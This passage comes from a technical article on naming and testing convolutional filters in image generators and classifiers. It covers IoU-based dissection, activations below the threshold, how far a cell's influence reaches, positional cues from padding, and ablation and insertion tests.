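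In all five cases where raters rejected the automatic name, the workers had seen only the top 20 images, while dissection had used 1,000. One filter highlights mostly sofas in its top 20 images, and the workers called it "sofa". Over the full sample it highlights mostly ceilings, and dissection labelled it "ceiling". The study counts this as a failure of dissection, but the top images had misled the workers, and "ceiling" better describes the filter's highlighted regions as a whole.

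For the remaining 47 of the 201 filters, people agreed on a name but dissection did not assign one. One of these filters consistently marks white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, left over from letterboxed photographs. The segmentation model has no category for these bars. Zhou and colleagues describe the same limitation in classifiers. A filter for "the corner of a room" gets no name because the concept is missing from the list, and a filter for the leg of a wooden stool may fail the cut-off because the nearest concept, "chair", is too broad.

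The list of names covers simple patterns less well. In an earlier study of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues asked workers whether a name described most of 15 highlighted patches. Among the filters that people could interpret, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted names written by people more often, at 91% in the last layer and 82% in the first. If the same holds in generators, names are less reliable for filters in the late layers, which mostly match textures and edges, than for filters in the middle layers.

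### Names that are too general

The raters in these studies looked only at images on which the filter was highly active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* explains why this is not enough, using an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter is active only on the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet".

| Name | Share of active images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
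|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A person who sees only the active images is estimating the first column. "Pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score because the person never sees the pictures that would rule out "animal". In the living-room study, raters could have accepted "furniture" for a sofa filter for the same reason. Their approval shows that a name fits the top images, but not that it is specific enough. The IoU distinguishes "pet" from "animal" because it also counts the places where the concept is present but the filter is not highlighted.

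The paper runs two tests on 18 scoring methods. In the missing-labels test, the researchers randomly delete about half of the labels for a filter's correct concept. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random inputs until it is about twice as common. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the filter, so a sound method should lower the score. A method passes if the score falls for more than 90% of filters, in both real and simulated networks.

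The IoU passes both tests, since it fell for 93.6% of real filters when labels were missing and for 99.8% when there were extra ones. The share of active images that fit the name failed the test with extra labels, where it fell for none of the filters. Only five of the 18 methods passed both tests. In another comparison, on units whose function the researchers already knew, correlation between activations and labels scored highest, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The IoU scored 0.81, and judging only the active images scored 0.67.

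These tests cover vision and language models, not image generators. They also assume that the labels are correct before the researchers alter them, whereas the labels for generated images come from a segmentation model that makes errors. The paper describes passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable method. Passing them also doesn't remove the size limits derived above.

Gale and colleagues describe a unit in a late layer of the classifier AlexNet that looks like a detector for monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most show one. But the data contain 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so the top 60 include only 5% of them, and 72 don't activate the unit at all. If the threshold is lowered enough to include most of the monarchs, more than 99% of the photographs above it show something else. The 99% figure overstates the problem, because monarchs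 appear in fewer than 0.2% of all the photographs and even a good detector would produce many false alarms. The other figures are enough to show that the name describes the top images much better than the unit.

### Names from language and vision-language models

Newer methods replace the fixed list of concepts with free text. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and their captions to find the phrase that best fits a unit's top images. Describe-and-Dissect crops the most active regions, describes them with a vision-language model and uses a language model to condense the descriptions into a name. MAIA gives a language model tools to choose, generate and edit test images.

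Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, name units by repeated trial and error:

1. Score the 1,000 ImageNet categories by how strongly their photographs activate the unit. Start a list with the five best and five random ones.
2. Ask a language model to propose a new name based on the list and its scores.
3. Have a text-to-image model make five pictures of the proposed concept.
4. Feed the pictures to the network and record the unit's average activation as the score of that name.
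5. Add the name to the list and repeat, ten times in all. Then ask for a more general name that covers the top three, and score it as well.

For one unit, the initial list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search ended at "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the final names were not on the initial list, which is a rough measure of how often a fixed vocabulary lacks the best word. A free-text method could also name the letterbox filter in the living-room generator.

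Scoring names with generated pictures has the opposite weakness to judging top images, because it fails to detect names that are too narrow. If a unit is active on all pets, pictures of dogs activate it strongly, so "dog" scores well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports this bias for evaluations based on generated inputs in general. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores in their main benchmark fail at least one of that paper's tests, so they add a comparison based on correlation. A separate model rates how well the name fits each image in a dataset, and they correlate the ratings with the unit's activations.

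On this measure, LINE has the highest average of the four methods, but it is only 0.047, where 1 would be a perfect match. Describe-and-Dissect is second at 0.041, though a bug in its original code lowered its results on two of the six networks. On the four convolutional classifiers alone, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE 0.056. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's weak results on the main benchmark to cropping, because crops can be hard to recognise. The correlations for convolutional networks don't support a general case against cropping. This matters for highlighted regions because they also isolate part of the image.

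Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on classifiers and on DINOv3, a network that learns from photographs without labels. In its present form, LINE can't work on the kitchen generator, because step 4 requires a network that takes images as input. The generator takes a random vector, and there is no simple way to find one that produces a picture of weightlifting. Methods that describe existing images are easier to transfer, since they need only generated kitchens with highlighted regions to make a first proposal.

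LINE also reduces each feature map to a single number before computing the score, so its names describe what appears somewhere in the image, whereas IoU measures how well the concept overlaps the highlighted region. Using IoU to check a free-text name for a generator's filter would still require a way to mark the concept pixel by pixel.

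## What does the filter do where nothing is highlighted?

Bau and colleagues found that filter 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows, and then tested how well it predicts windows. They compared 800 generated kitchens in which windows cover more than 5% of the image, according to a segmentation model, with 800 in which they do not. A cut-off of 8.03 on the filter's peak activation separated the two groups with 78.2% accuracy. But the generator often drew large windows while filter 314 was inactive, and the paper shows two such kitchens.

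Top-activating images are evidence that a window is present when the filter fires, meaning that its peak exceeds the cut-off. They don't show whether the filter fires whenever a window is present, because they never include a window on which it stayed inactive.

The accuracy figure combines both kinds of error. At 78.2%, about 349 of the 1,600 kitchens fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. If half of these errors were missed windows, the filter would miss 22% of the large windows, and if all of them were, it would miss 44%. Raising the cut-off usually makes a firing filter stronger evidence of a window, but it may also increase the number of missed windows and can't reduce it.

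That inference is also less safe when large windows are rarer. Half of the test images had one because Bau and colleagues chose them that way. Suppose that only 100 kitchens in an ordinary sample of 1,000 have a large window, and that the filter's error rate is the same for kitchens with and without one. The filter would then exceed the cut-off on 78 of these 100 kitchens and on 196 of the other 900, so only 28% of the kitchens above the cut-off would have a large window. Some of the rest might have a small window, since the test counts only large ones.

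Bau and colleagues suggest that other filters may produce the windows that filter 314 misses. The filter may also correspond to one style of window, or to a part that isn't visible in every kitchen. The segmentation model may also have mislabelled some bright panels as windows.

### Objects that the filter misses

The same gap appears in classifiers. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) picked, for each of 682 concepts, the filter whose top-0.5% regions matched it best, then scored that filter on each photograph of the concept separately. For "dog" and "train", the best filter's IoU was 0 on many photographs, often because no activation exceeded the threshold. The visualisation would then be completely dark even though the photograph contains a dog or a train.

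A single IoU for the whole sample can't show this. Suppose 100 photographs each contain a dog of the same size. One filter covers 30% of the dog in every photograph and nothing else. Another covers the whole dog in 30 photographs and is inactive in the other 70. Both have an IoU of 0.30, but the second filter has better-looking top-activating images, even though it misses 70 dogs. Fong and Vedaldi write that the pooled score does not account for the missed photographs at all. That is slightly too strong, because the dogs in them still enlarge the union and so lower the score, but the score doesn't show how many photographs the filter missed.

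They propose showing examples from the whole range of IoU scores. For each concept, they leave out photographs with an IoU of 0, sort the rest and show one from each decile. For "dog" and "aeroplane", regions from the best single filter were hard to interpret except in the higher deciles. Regions from a weighted combination of filters were informative for most examples, including some in the lowest decile.

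These are deciles of IoU, not of activation, so the row still omits the photographs where the filter missed the object completely, and every photograph in it contains the concept. The row shows how unevenly a filter matches dogs, but not what else it matches.

For a generator, one could answer this by sorting 1,000 images by peak activation and showing one from each successive hundred. These pictures would have to show the feature map in shades, because the usual threshold would leave most of them dark. If a filter's top 1% of activations all lie in 40 images, as in the earlier example with blocks of 64 cells, at least nine of the ten pictures would be dark. Synthesised visualisations are not a safe substitute, because people can make them misleading.

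### What a filter matches at lower activations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, gave each filter five labels instead of one. They built on a method by Mu and Andreas (2020) that extends dissection from single concepts to short logical formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Their procedure has four steps:

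1. Collect all of a filter's non-zero activations over a set of labelled photographs.
2. Divide them into five ranges with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby values.
3. For each range, mark the positions where the enlarged feature map falls within it.
4. Search for the formula of up to three concepts, joined by OR, AND or AND NOT, that has the highest IoU with those positions.

They used five ranges because adding more mostly repeated the same labels. Their main experiments cover the last layer of an existing ResNet18 classifier that recognises types of scene, which they used without further training.

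For some filters, the five labels are related. Filter 455 matches streets in every range, in more specific settings as the activation rises. But filter 368 matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. A picture that highlights only the top range would show one of these three concepts and leave the others dark.

La Rosa and colleagues tested general forms of the two claims about windows. The table gives their averages, which count any overlap, even of a single pixel.

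| Activations | Of images active in this range, share where the active region touches the labelled concept | Of images with the concept, share where the active region touches it | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single concept | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| Highest range | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Second highest | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
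| Second lowest | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Lowest | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.27 |

With the usual threshold, the highlighted region overlaps the concept in only 14% of the images that have a highlight. In the other 86%, the highlight falls on something the label doesn't describe, so the label is incomplete even for the activations the picture shows. Widening the region to the whole top range raises the overlap figure to 21%, a small gain given that individual filters differ from the average by about 20 percentage points.

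The high scores at the bottom of the table are less impressive than they look, because labels for the lowest range are often unions of colours, or of colours and very common things such as sky, and nearly every photograph contains one of them. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got labels of this kind. They conclude that the search returns such labels when activations are effectively random, and they call ranges with these labels "unspecialised".

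In ResNet18, the lowest range was unspecialised for 93% of 128 randomly chosen filters. This partly justifies focusing on high values, since there may be nothing specific to find just above zero. But the second-lowest range was unspecialised for 37% of filters, and the upper three for 1% or less. The usual threshold covers only the extreme top of those three ranges.

### How stable are the extra labels?

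The label also depends on the threshold. La Rosa and colleagues relabelled 100 filters at six levels, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the threshold fell, more of the labels were colours and fewer were objects. They argue that region size can't fully explain this, because colours and objects cover similar areas in the data but moved in opposite directions. Equally wide ranges taken from the lowest activations gave a different mix of labels again.

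They attribute this to filters recognising different concepts at different levels of activation. Their result for untrained networks suggests another explanation, which is that a lower threshold includes more unspecialised activations, and these make a colour label more likely regardless of what the filter matches at its peak activation. Both effects may contribute.

La Rosa and colleagues also found that lower activations often surround the object marked by the highest ones. For example, a filter's highest activations might match a building and its lower ones the sky around it. Enlarging the feature map may cause some of this, because it surrounds every peak with a ring of moderate activation. A label for the middle range could then name whatever is usually next to the object.

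Mu and Andreas looked at the highest activations alone and found that 31% of filters had several unrelated meanings. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 filters across all five ranges and put the share at about 85%. They caution in a footnote that the judgement is subjective and the numbers are only an indication.

A filter passes the wider test only if all five labels are related, so it has five chances to fail. If each range independently had a 31% chance of adding an unrelated meaning, 84% of filters would fail (1 − 0.69⁵). The ranges of one filter are not really independent, but the calculation shows that most of the rise could come from testing more ranges, even if lower activations are no more mixed than high ones. Either way, a filter that looks consistent at its highest activations often matches something unrelated at lower ones.

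The search for formulas adds to the uncertainty. It normally extends only the five best formulas at each length, so it can discard a shorter formula that the best one is built from. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. On data in which several concepts can apply to the same pixel, the usual search returned a different formula for 9% of filters in ResNet18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet161. Segmented images of generated kitchens are data of this kind, because one pixel can be "oven", "metal" and "grey" at once.

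The scores barely changed, with the average IoU for the affected filters in DenseNet161 rising from 0.039 to 0.041. A formula's meaning can therefore change while its fit stays almost the same. One label from the usual search was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the filter ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the data contain no such scenes to support that reading. The optimal formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", applies the exception to flowers, for which the data contain examples.

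This follow-up does not yet settle what happens at lower activations. Its main experiments again use the top 0.5%. A study of the full range would have to include unspecialised activations, on which the algorithm can become much slower.

### Do the lower activations affect the output?

A filter could match many things at low activations without those activations affecting the output. La Rosa and colleagues tested for an effect by masking one activation range at a time and counting how often the classifier changed its prediction.

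| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Highest range | 13.8% |
| Second highest | 11.6% |
| Middle | 12.3% |
| Second lowest | 12.9% |
| Lowest | 9.7% |

They conclude that the network uses the full range of activations. Even the lowest range, which mostly has no specific label, changed almost one prediction in ten. But the test does not compare equal numbers of activations. The lower ranges probably contain many more positions than the top 0.5%. If so, a single high activation has much more influence than a single low one, even though the totals are similar.

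Oikarinen and Weng (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, 2024) measured the balance more directly. They ablated every filter of the classifier ResNet-50, one at a time, and recorded how much the accuracy and the loss (the measure of error used in training) changed on each ImageNet validation photograph. They then ranked the photographs by the filter's average activation and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the highest-ranked photograph.

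| Most activating photographs | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 10% of photographs account for about 30% of the filter's effect, three times what they would if every photograph mattered equally. Each of the top 100 matters on average 7.6 times as much as a typical photograph, so high activations deserve extra attention. But 98.5% of the filter's effect falls on photographs outside the top 100.

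In the last group of layers, filter 136 matches snow and skiing at high activations but dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who saw only its top images would name it after snow, much as workers called a living-room filter "sofa" although most of its highlighted area was ceiling. Filter 140 in the same group matches birds at all activation levels, but the kind of bird varies with the level, so the top images give a name that is roughly correct but too narrow.

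### Concepts that suppress a filter

A dark area may also contain something that lowers the filter's activation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define a filter as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the filter's activation. This requires only a negative weight on an earlier filter that responds to the concept, and some other input that keeps the later filter's activation high when the concept is missing.

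To find out how common this is, they took the 100 photographs that most activated each filter in the last convolutional part of several classifiers. They pasted a 48×48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and recorded the average activation.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| One that strongly activates the filter | 3.88 | 0.25 |
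| One that activates it least | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Pasting in random patches had little effect, so the large drop in the bottom row comes from what those patches show and not from the pasting. In the examples Hesse and colleagues examined, a filter matched features of one dog breed and was suppressed by features of a similar breed, which helps a classifier tell the two apart. The top-activating images would show only the breed that the filter matches.

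In this experiment, Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had put after NOT in the formulas above, and the activation fell no further than with random patches (2.51 against 2.53 in VGG19). "Flower AND NOT dining room" therefore describes where the active region lies in the data, and is not evidence that dining rooms suppress the filter.

The recorded activations of the classifiers in La Rosa and colleagues' main experiments cannot show suppression, because these classifiers use a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero. A filter that something has strongly suppressed gets the same value as one with nothing relevant in view. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for the lowest values before the ReLU.

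They mention image generators only as future work, suggesting that a similar search could find the concepts that suppress parts of a generated image. The test would need a different design, because a generator has no input photograph to paste a patch into. For example, one could force a set of cabinet filters on in layer 4 and record whether filter 314 becomes less active in layer 5. Finding that filter 314 is less active wherever there are cabinets would not be enough to show suppression, since the layout of the room could explain both.

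### Which findings carry over to generators?

Apart from the window test, all of these measurements come from classifiers. Activations below the threshold also matter in generators, because the next convolutional layer multiplies every activation by a weight, whether or not it reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 8, a cell at 7.9 is dark, but it contributes almost as much as a bright cell at 8. Many weak activations can also outweigh a few strong ones. If the top 1% average 10 and the other 99% average 0.5, 83% of the filter's total activation lies in the dark area.

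The finding that low activations are mostly unspecialised is harder to transfer to image generators because it depends on the activation function. La Rosa and colleagues compared activations recorded after a ReLU in ResNet18 with those from a DenseNet161 layer that has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative.

| Range | Unspecialised, with ReLU | Unspecialised, without ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 93% | 5% |
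| Second lowest | 37% | 60% |
| Middle | 1% | 95% |
| Second highest | 0% | 30% |
| Highest | 0% | 5% |

In both networks, the activations near zero are the ones without a specific label. Without a ReLU, these lie in the middle of the range, and the most negative activations have specific labels as often as the most positive ones.

The kitchen generator falls between the two cases because its leaky activation function shrinks negative values without removing them. Its strongly negative activations, which stay dark in the picture, may therefore match particular concepts. This weakens the case for looking only at high values, but how much depends on whether the later layers use the shrunken values, and the classifier results can't establish that.

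The exact figure of 85% for filters with unrelated meanings should not carry over to a kitchen generator. La Rosa and colleagues used photographs of many kinds of scene, so one filter could match both windmills and closets. A kitchen generator doesn't normally draw windmills. Its filters may still combine unrelated things, such as lamp shades and floor tiles, but there are fewer to combine. The coverage figures have a similar limitation.

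Oikarinen and Weng also found that the top photographs account for less of a filter's effect in early layers than in late ones. La Rosa and colleagues studied the last layer of their classifier, while the filters that match objects in the kitchen generator are mostly near layer 5 of 15. But a generator runs in the opposite direction to a classifier, from a coarse layout to pixels, so it is unclear which of its layers should resemble which part of a classifier.

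Weak activations are in one way easier to study in a generator than in a classifier. A classifier's prediction changes only when the evidence crosses a boundary, so small effects can go unnoticed, whereas a generated image changes by degrees. One could set only filter 314's activations between, say, 2 and 8 to zero, run the remaining layers and compare the resulting kitchen with the original pixel by pixel. If the windows that weren't highlighted became fainter, the filter's activations below the cut-off were contributing to them.

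## Does the highlighted area show where the filter acts on the image?

The highlighted area is a rough guide to where a filter acts, and it is less reliable for small regions. It marks the cells where the filter's activation was high, but later layers can spread a cell's effect far beyond its patch of the image. A region can also fall on an object only because the filter is active in the part of the frame where that object usually appears.

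### The outline is finer than the data

A feature map in layer 5 has 256 numbers, and the software turns them into an outline on an image of 65,536 pixels. Most of the shape of that outline comes from the interpolation formula. Suppose one cell has an activation of 10, its neighbours are zero and the threshold is 5. Between four neighbouring cell centres, the enlarged value is 10(1 − s)(1 − q), so the edge of the region follows the curve

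(1 − s)(1 − q) = 0.5

The edge is 8 pixels from the cell's centre horizontally and 6.6 pixels diagonally, which makes the region look rounded, but the network did not compute this curve. The generator enlarges its grids by copying each cell into a 2×2 block, so a picture made of square blocks would be at least as faithful to it.

The region's edge also moves outwards as the activation rises, so differences of less than a cell's width between a region and an object are weak evidence about the filter. Even so, a region with the same size and shape as a lamp shade 48 pixels square, but shifted half a cell to the left, has an IoU of only 0.71 with it.

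The network may still encode precisely where the lamp shade ends. Layer 5 has 512 filters, and their values at one cell can together describe where an edge runs within that patch, which the picture of a single filter can't show.

### How far one cell can reach

The output reach of a cell is the set of pixels it can influence through the later layers. This reach depends on the size of each convolution's window and the size of the grid. In their Progressive GAN paper, Karras and colleagues list the layers of a generator for 1024×1024-pixel images. After the first layer, every convolution has a 3×3 window except the last, which is 1×1. For smaller images, they leave out the blocks with the largest grids. Leaving out two blocks gives 256×256 pixels and 15 layers, matching the layout Bau and colleagues report for the kitchen generator.

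Each 3×3 convolution spreads a cell's influence by one cell in every direction. Layer 6 has the same grid as layer 5, so it adds 16 pixels on each side. Layers 7 and 8 have cells of 8 pixels and add 8 each, and so on through layer 14:

16 + (8 + 8) + (4 + 4) + (2 + 2) + (1 + 1) = 46 pixels

A cell in layer 5 can therefore influence a square of 46 + 16 + 46 = 108 pixels on a side. Layer 4 reaches 62 pixels on each side, because it comes just before a doubling and layers 5 and 6 each add 16 pixels. The same calculation works for the other layers, for cells far enough from the edge of the image.

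| Layer | Width of a cell in pixels | Reach beyond the cell on each side | Width of the whole square | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 62 | 156 | 37% |
| 5 | 16 | 46 | 108 | 18% |
| 6 | 16 | 30 | 76 | 9% |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 36 | 2% |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.05% |
| 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.002% |

The picture shows location most precisely in the late layers, where filters mostly match colours and textures. In layers 4 and 5, where filters match objects, a single cell can affect between a sixth and two fifths of the image.

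### Influence is usually strongest near the centre

The 108-pixel square is the outer limit of the cell's reach. A pixel in its far corner depends on the cell through only one spatial route, which moves diagonally outwards at all nine convolutions. A pixel at the centre depends on the cell through about 42 million routes, because steps in opposite directions cancel.

If every route had the same weight, 10% of the cell's influence would fall on its own patch of 16×16 pixels, and 67% would fall on the block of 3×3 patches around it. These shares come from counting routes, not from measurements. In a trained network, larger weights on some routes can concentrate the influence more tightly or shift it to one side.

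The same count shows why the size of the region matters. When a whole block of cells is active, much of the effect that spreads outside one cell's patch of the image lands on the patches of other active cells.

| Highlighted cells | Share of routes that end inside the block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3×3 | 50% |
| 8×8 | 79% |

A highlighted region that covers a sofa is therefore a fair first guess at where a filter in layer 5 acts, although its edges are uncertain. But a spot one cell wide on a lamp is a poor guess, because most of the routes from that cell lead to pixels outside the spot.

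### How a filter can follow position instead of content

A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so in principle it can't distinguish the top of the image from the bottom, but generators have several sources of information about position. In a Progressive GAN, the first layer has separate weights for each cell of its 4×4 output grid. The later StyleGAN starts every image from the same 4×4 grid of learned values.

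Another source is zero padding. At the edge of a grid, part of the 3×3 window lies outside, and the network fills that part with zeros. Suppose every cell in a grid is 1 and all nine weights are 1. The result is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners, so the output depends on position even though the input is uniform. Each further layer carries the difference one cell inwards. In the kitchen generator, padding in layer 2 affects the outer ring of the 4×4 grid, which becomes two rings when the grid doubles to 8×8. Layers 3 and 4 add one ring each, and four rings cover the whole grid, so padding can influence every cell by layer 4.

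Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, tested whether generators use this information. They replaced the learned starting grid in StyleGAN2, a revised StyleGAN, with a single value repeated everywhere. Without padding, one colour or pattern covered the whole image, but with padding, the images still had structure along their borders that was similar from image to image.

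They also trained generators without padding and measured image quality with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares small patches of generated and real images and is lower when the patches are more alike.

| Generator and training images | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, but with coordinates added at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces | 4.1 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
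| DCGAN (an older design), bedrooms | 19.1 | 31.2 | 17.9 |

Removing padding doubled the distance for the Progressive GAN, and the faces lost their structure. Supplying coordinates in another form undid about two thirds of the damage, which is good evidence that the missing position information caused most of it. Xu and colleagues also argue that the position information from padding is clear near borders and corners but vague in the middle. Their experiments concern whole generators, so they don't show how many individual filters follow position, or whether any filter named after an object does.

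Copying cells into 2×2 blocks also gives the network information about position. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) explains that the blocks remain visible after doubling, so a network can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. Since this happens at every grid size, the network can combine this information into exact coordinates. The visible result is "texture sticking", in which fine detail such as fur stays at the same pixels while the animal moves.

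### Faces and other aligned images

Position and content are hardest to separate when the training images are aligned. Every photograph in the Progressive GAN's face dataset was cropped according to the positions of the eyes and mouth. The crop is at least four times as wide as the distance between the eyes, and its centre is slightly below the midpoint between them. The cropping formula implies that, in a 256×256-pixel version, each eye is at most about 32 pixels to the side of the centre and about 7 pixels above it. When the distance between the eyes sets the size of the crop, the sideways distance is almost exactly 32 pixels.

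In a 16×16 feature map, the left eye is therefore in nearly the same one or two cells in every image. A filter that was always active in those cells would get about the same highlighted regions, and the same IoU, as one that responded to left eyes. A viewer couldn't tell which kind of filter it was by looking at the top-activating images.

Rooms are less uniform, but position alone may still explain why two filters in the first layer of the living-room generator tend towards "ceiling". The same doubt applies to the letterbox filter in that generator, because its white bars are always in the same place.

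Karras, Aittala and colleagues measured how far generators depend on position. They shifted the starting input, generated an image and compared it with the original image shifted by the same amount. If position had no effect, the two would match. The table gives their scores as the typical error per pixel, expressed as a percentage of the full range of pixel values.

| Training images | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN3 |
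|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, aligned | 21% | 0.09% |
| FFHQ faces, not aligned | 16% | 0.08% |
| MetFaces, aligned | 15% | 0.05% |
| MetFaces, not aligned | 12% | 0.06% |

Among other changes to StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 replaces padding with a margin of extra cells around the image and uses much smoother enlargement. The StyleGAN2 in the table has a modified starting input that can be shifted. Its error is larger for aligned faces in both datasets, as one would expect if alignment encourages a generator to rely on position. But the difference is modest and could partly reflect differences in contrast between the datasets.

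Even StyleGAN3 doesn't remove the problem completely. When it was trained on aligned faces, the teeth did not move correctly as the head turned. Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator scores images higher when the front teeth are at particular pixels. If so, the problem comes from training, and a better generator design can't remove it.

The kitchen generator's training method may add to the problem. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, report that progressively grown generators strongly tend to place details at particular positions. When a face moves smoothly across the image, its eyes or teeth may stay in place and then jump to the next such position. They observed this in faces and did not examine individual filters, so it is unknown how much this matters for lamp shades in kitchens.

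### Normalisation can carry an effect across the whole image

The output reach calculated above assumes that only convolutions move information between positions. Progressive GANs satisfy this assumption because their pixelwise normalisation treats each position separately. Normalisation can therefore make a very active filter weaken the other filters at its own position, but not at any other position.

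The original StyleGAN instead normalises each feature map as a whole, subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which depend on every cell. Suppose half the cells in a 16×16 map are at 1 and half at −1, giving a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one of the cells at 1 rises to 50, the mean becomes 0.19 and the standard deviation 3.27. The normalised value of a cell at 1 in the opposite corner then falls from 1 to (1 − 0.19) / 3.27, or about 0.25. Every cell's output reach is therefore the entire image.

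StyleGAN appears to make use of this. Its images often contain blobs that look like water droplets, and Karras and colleagues found the same blobs in all feature maps at resolutions of 64×64 and above, even when the final image showed none. They propose that the generator creates a strong local spike to control the scale of the signal everywhere else. In support of this, the droplets disappeared when they removed the normalisation, and the rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted throughout.

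A top-1% picture of such a filter would probably highlight the droplet. The highlighted region would show where the activation is high, but it would be a badly misleading guide to where the filter acts, because the spike would mainly affect the rest of the image.

StyleGAN2 avoids this problem by rescaling the convolution's weights by an amount calculated from the weights and the image's style settings, without using the feature map. A spike in one corner of the map then doesn't change the scale in another, so the limits on how far an activation can affect the output apply again.

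### Checks that a reader can run

The check for position that needs the least computation is to average, cell by cell, the 1,000 feature maps already recorded for the picture. If a filter depends only on position, every map will look like the average. If it follows objects whose position varies between images, the average will be nearly flat and the individual maps will differ from it. A filter for ceilings would fall in between, so a second step is to find images with the object in an unusual place and see whether the highlighted region is on the object or where the object would normally be. This second step helps little with aligned faces, because the eyes are almost always in the same place.

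The results of shifting or cropping the internal grid are easy to misread, because they reveal only the effect of padding in the later layers. If one moves all 512 feature maps of layer 5 one cell to the right and runs the remaining layers, the kitchen moves 16 pixels to the right. Away from the edges, this has to happen whatever the filters represent, because the later layers use the same weights everywhere and any position information already in the maps moves with them. Similarly, cropping the grid to 12×12 cells doesn't change pixels more than 46 pixels from the new edges.

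A more informative test is to shift only the feature map of filter 381 and leave the other 511 in place. If the lamp shade moves with it, the filter helps determine where the lamp shade appears. If the lamp shade stays, other filters may fix its position, or filter 381 may have too little effect to move it. Repeating the test with a group of lamp filters would help distinguish these cases.

One can measure where the filter acts by raising its activation slightly in a single cell, running the remaining layers and recording the change in each pixel. Averaging these changes over many images and cells gives an area of influence to compare with the 16-pixel patch assumed in the picture and the 108-pixel limit. If most of the change falls within a patch or two of the cell, the highlighted regions are a reasonable map of where that filter acts.

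## Does the filter cause the objects it is highlighted on?

Small sets of filters cause some of the objects that their highlighted regions cover, as shown by experiments that force about twenty filters on or off together. A match between a single filter's region and an object is a good reason to run such an experiment, but doesn't by itself show that the filter causes the object.

The generator computes a filter's activation before it produces the image, so a lamp shade in the image can't have caused the activation, but something earlier in the network may have caused both. In their PNAS paper, Bau and colleagues therefore treat a correlation between a filter and an object as suggestive, but not as proof that the filter causes the object.

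Suppose an earlier filter drives two filters, A and B, in layer 5. Both have activation 10 wherever the image will contain a lamp shade and 0 elsewhere. The later layers could use them in several ways.

| When the later layers draw a lamp shade | Ablate A | Ablate A and B | Insert A where there is no lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is above 5 | Lamp stays | Lamp disappears | Nothing appears |
| A + B is above 5 | Lamp stays | Lamp disappears | Lamp appears |
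| A + B is above 15 | Lamp disappears | Lamp disappears | Nothing appears |

The pictures of filter A are identical in all three cases, and so is its IoU with "lamp". If the later layers use only filter B, A has no effect. If either filter is enough, ablating A alone wrongly suggests that it has no role, and only inserting A reveals its role. If both are necessary, ablating A reveals its role, but inserting A alone doesn't. Researchers therefore need to use both interventions and apply them to several filters at once.

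### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

Let U be a set of filters in one layer and P a set of positions in that layer's grid. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues split the feature maps into the activations of U at P and all the rest, which they leave unchanged. If f stands for the later layers, the three images to compare are

original: x = f(activations of U at P, rest)

ablated: x₀ = f(0, rest)

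inserted: x₁ = f(k, rest)

Here k holds one constant for each filter in U, equal to the filter's mean activation where the concept is present, weighted by how much of each cell the concept covers. For doors, k is roughly each filter's activation on a typical door.

The average causal effect of U on concept c is

ACE = E[ s(c, x₁) ] − E[ s(c, x₀) ]

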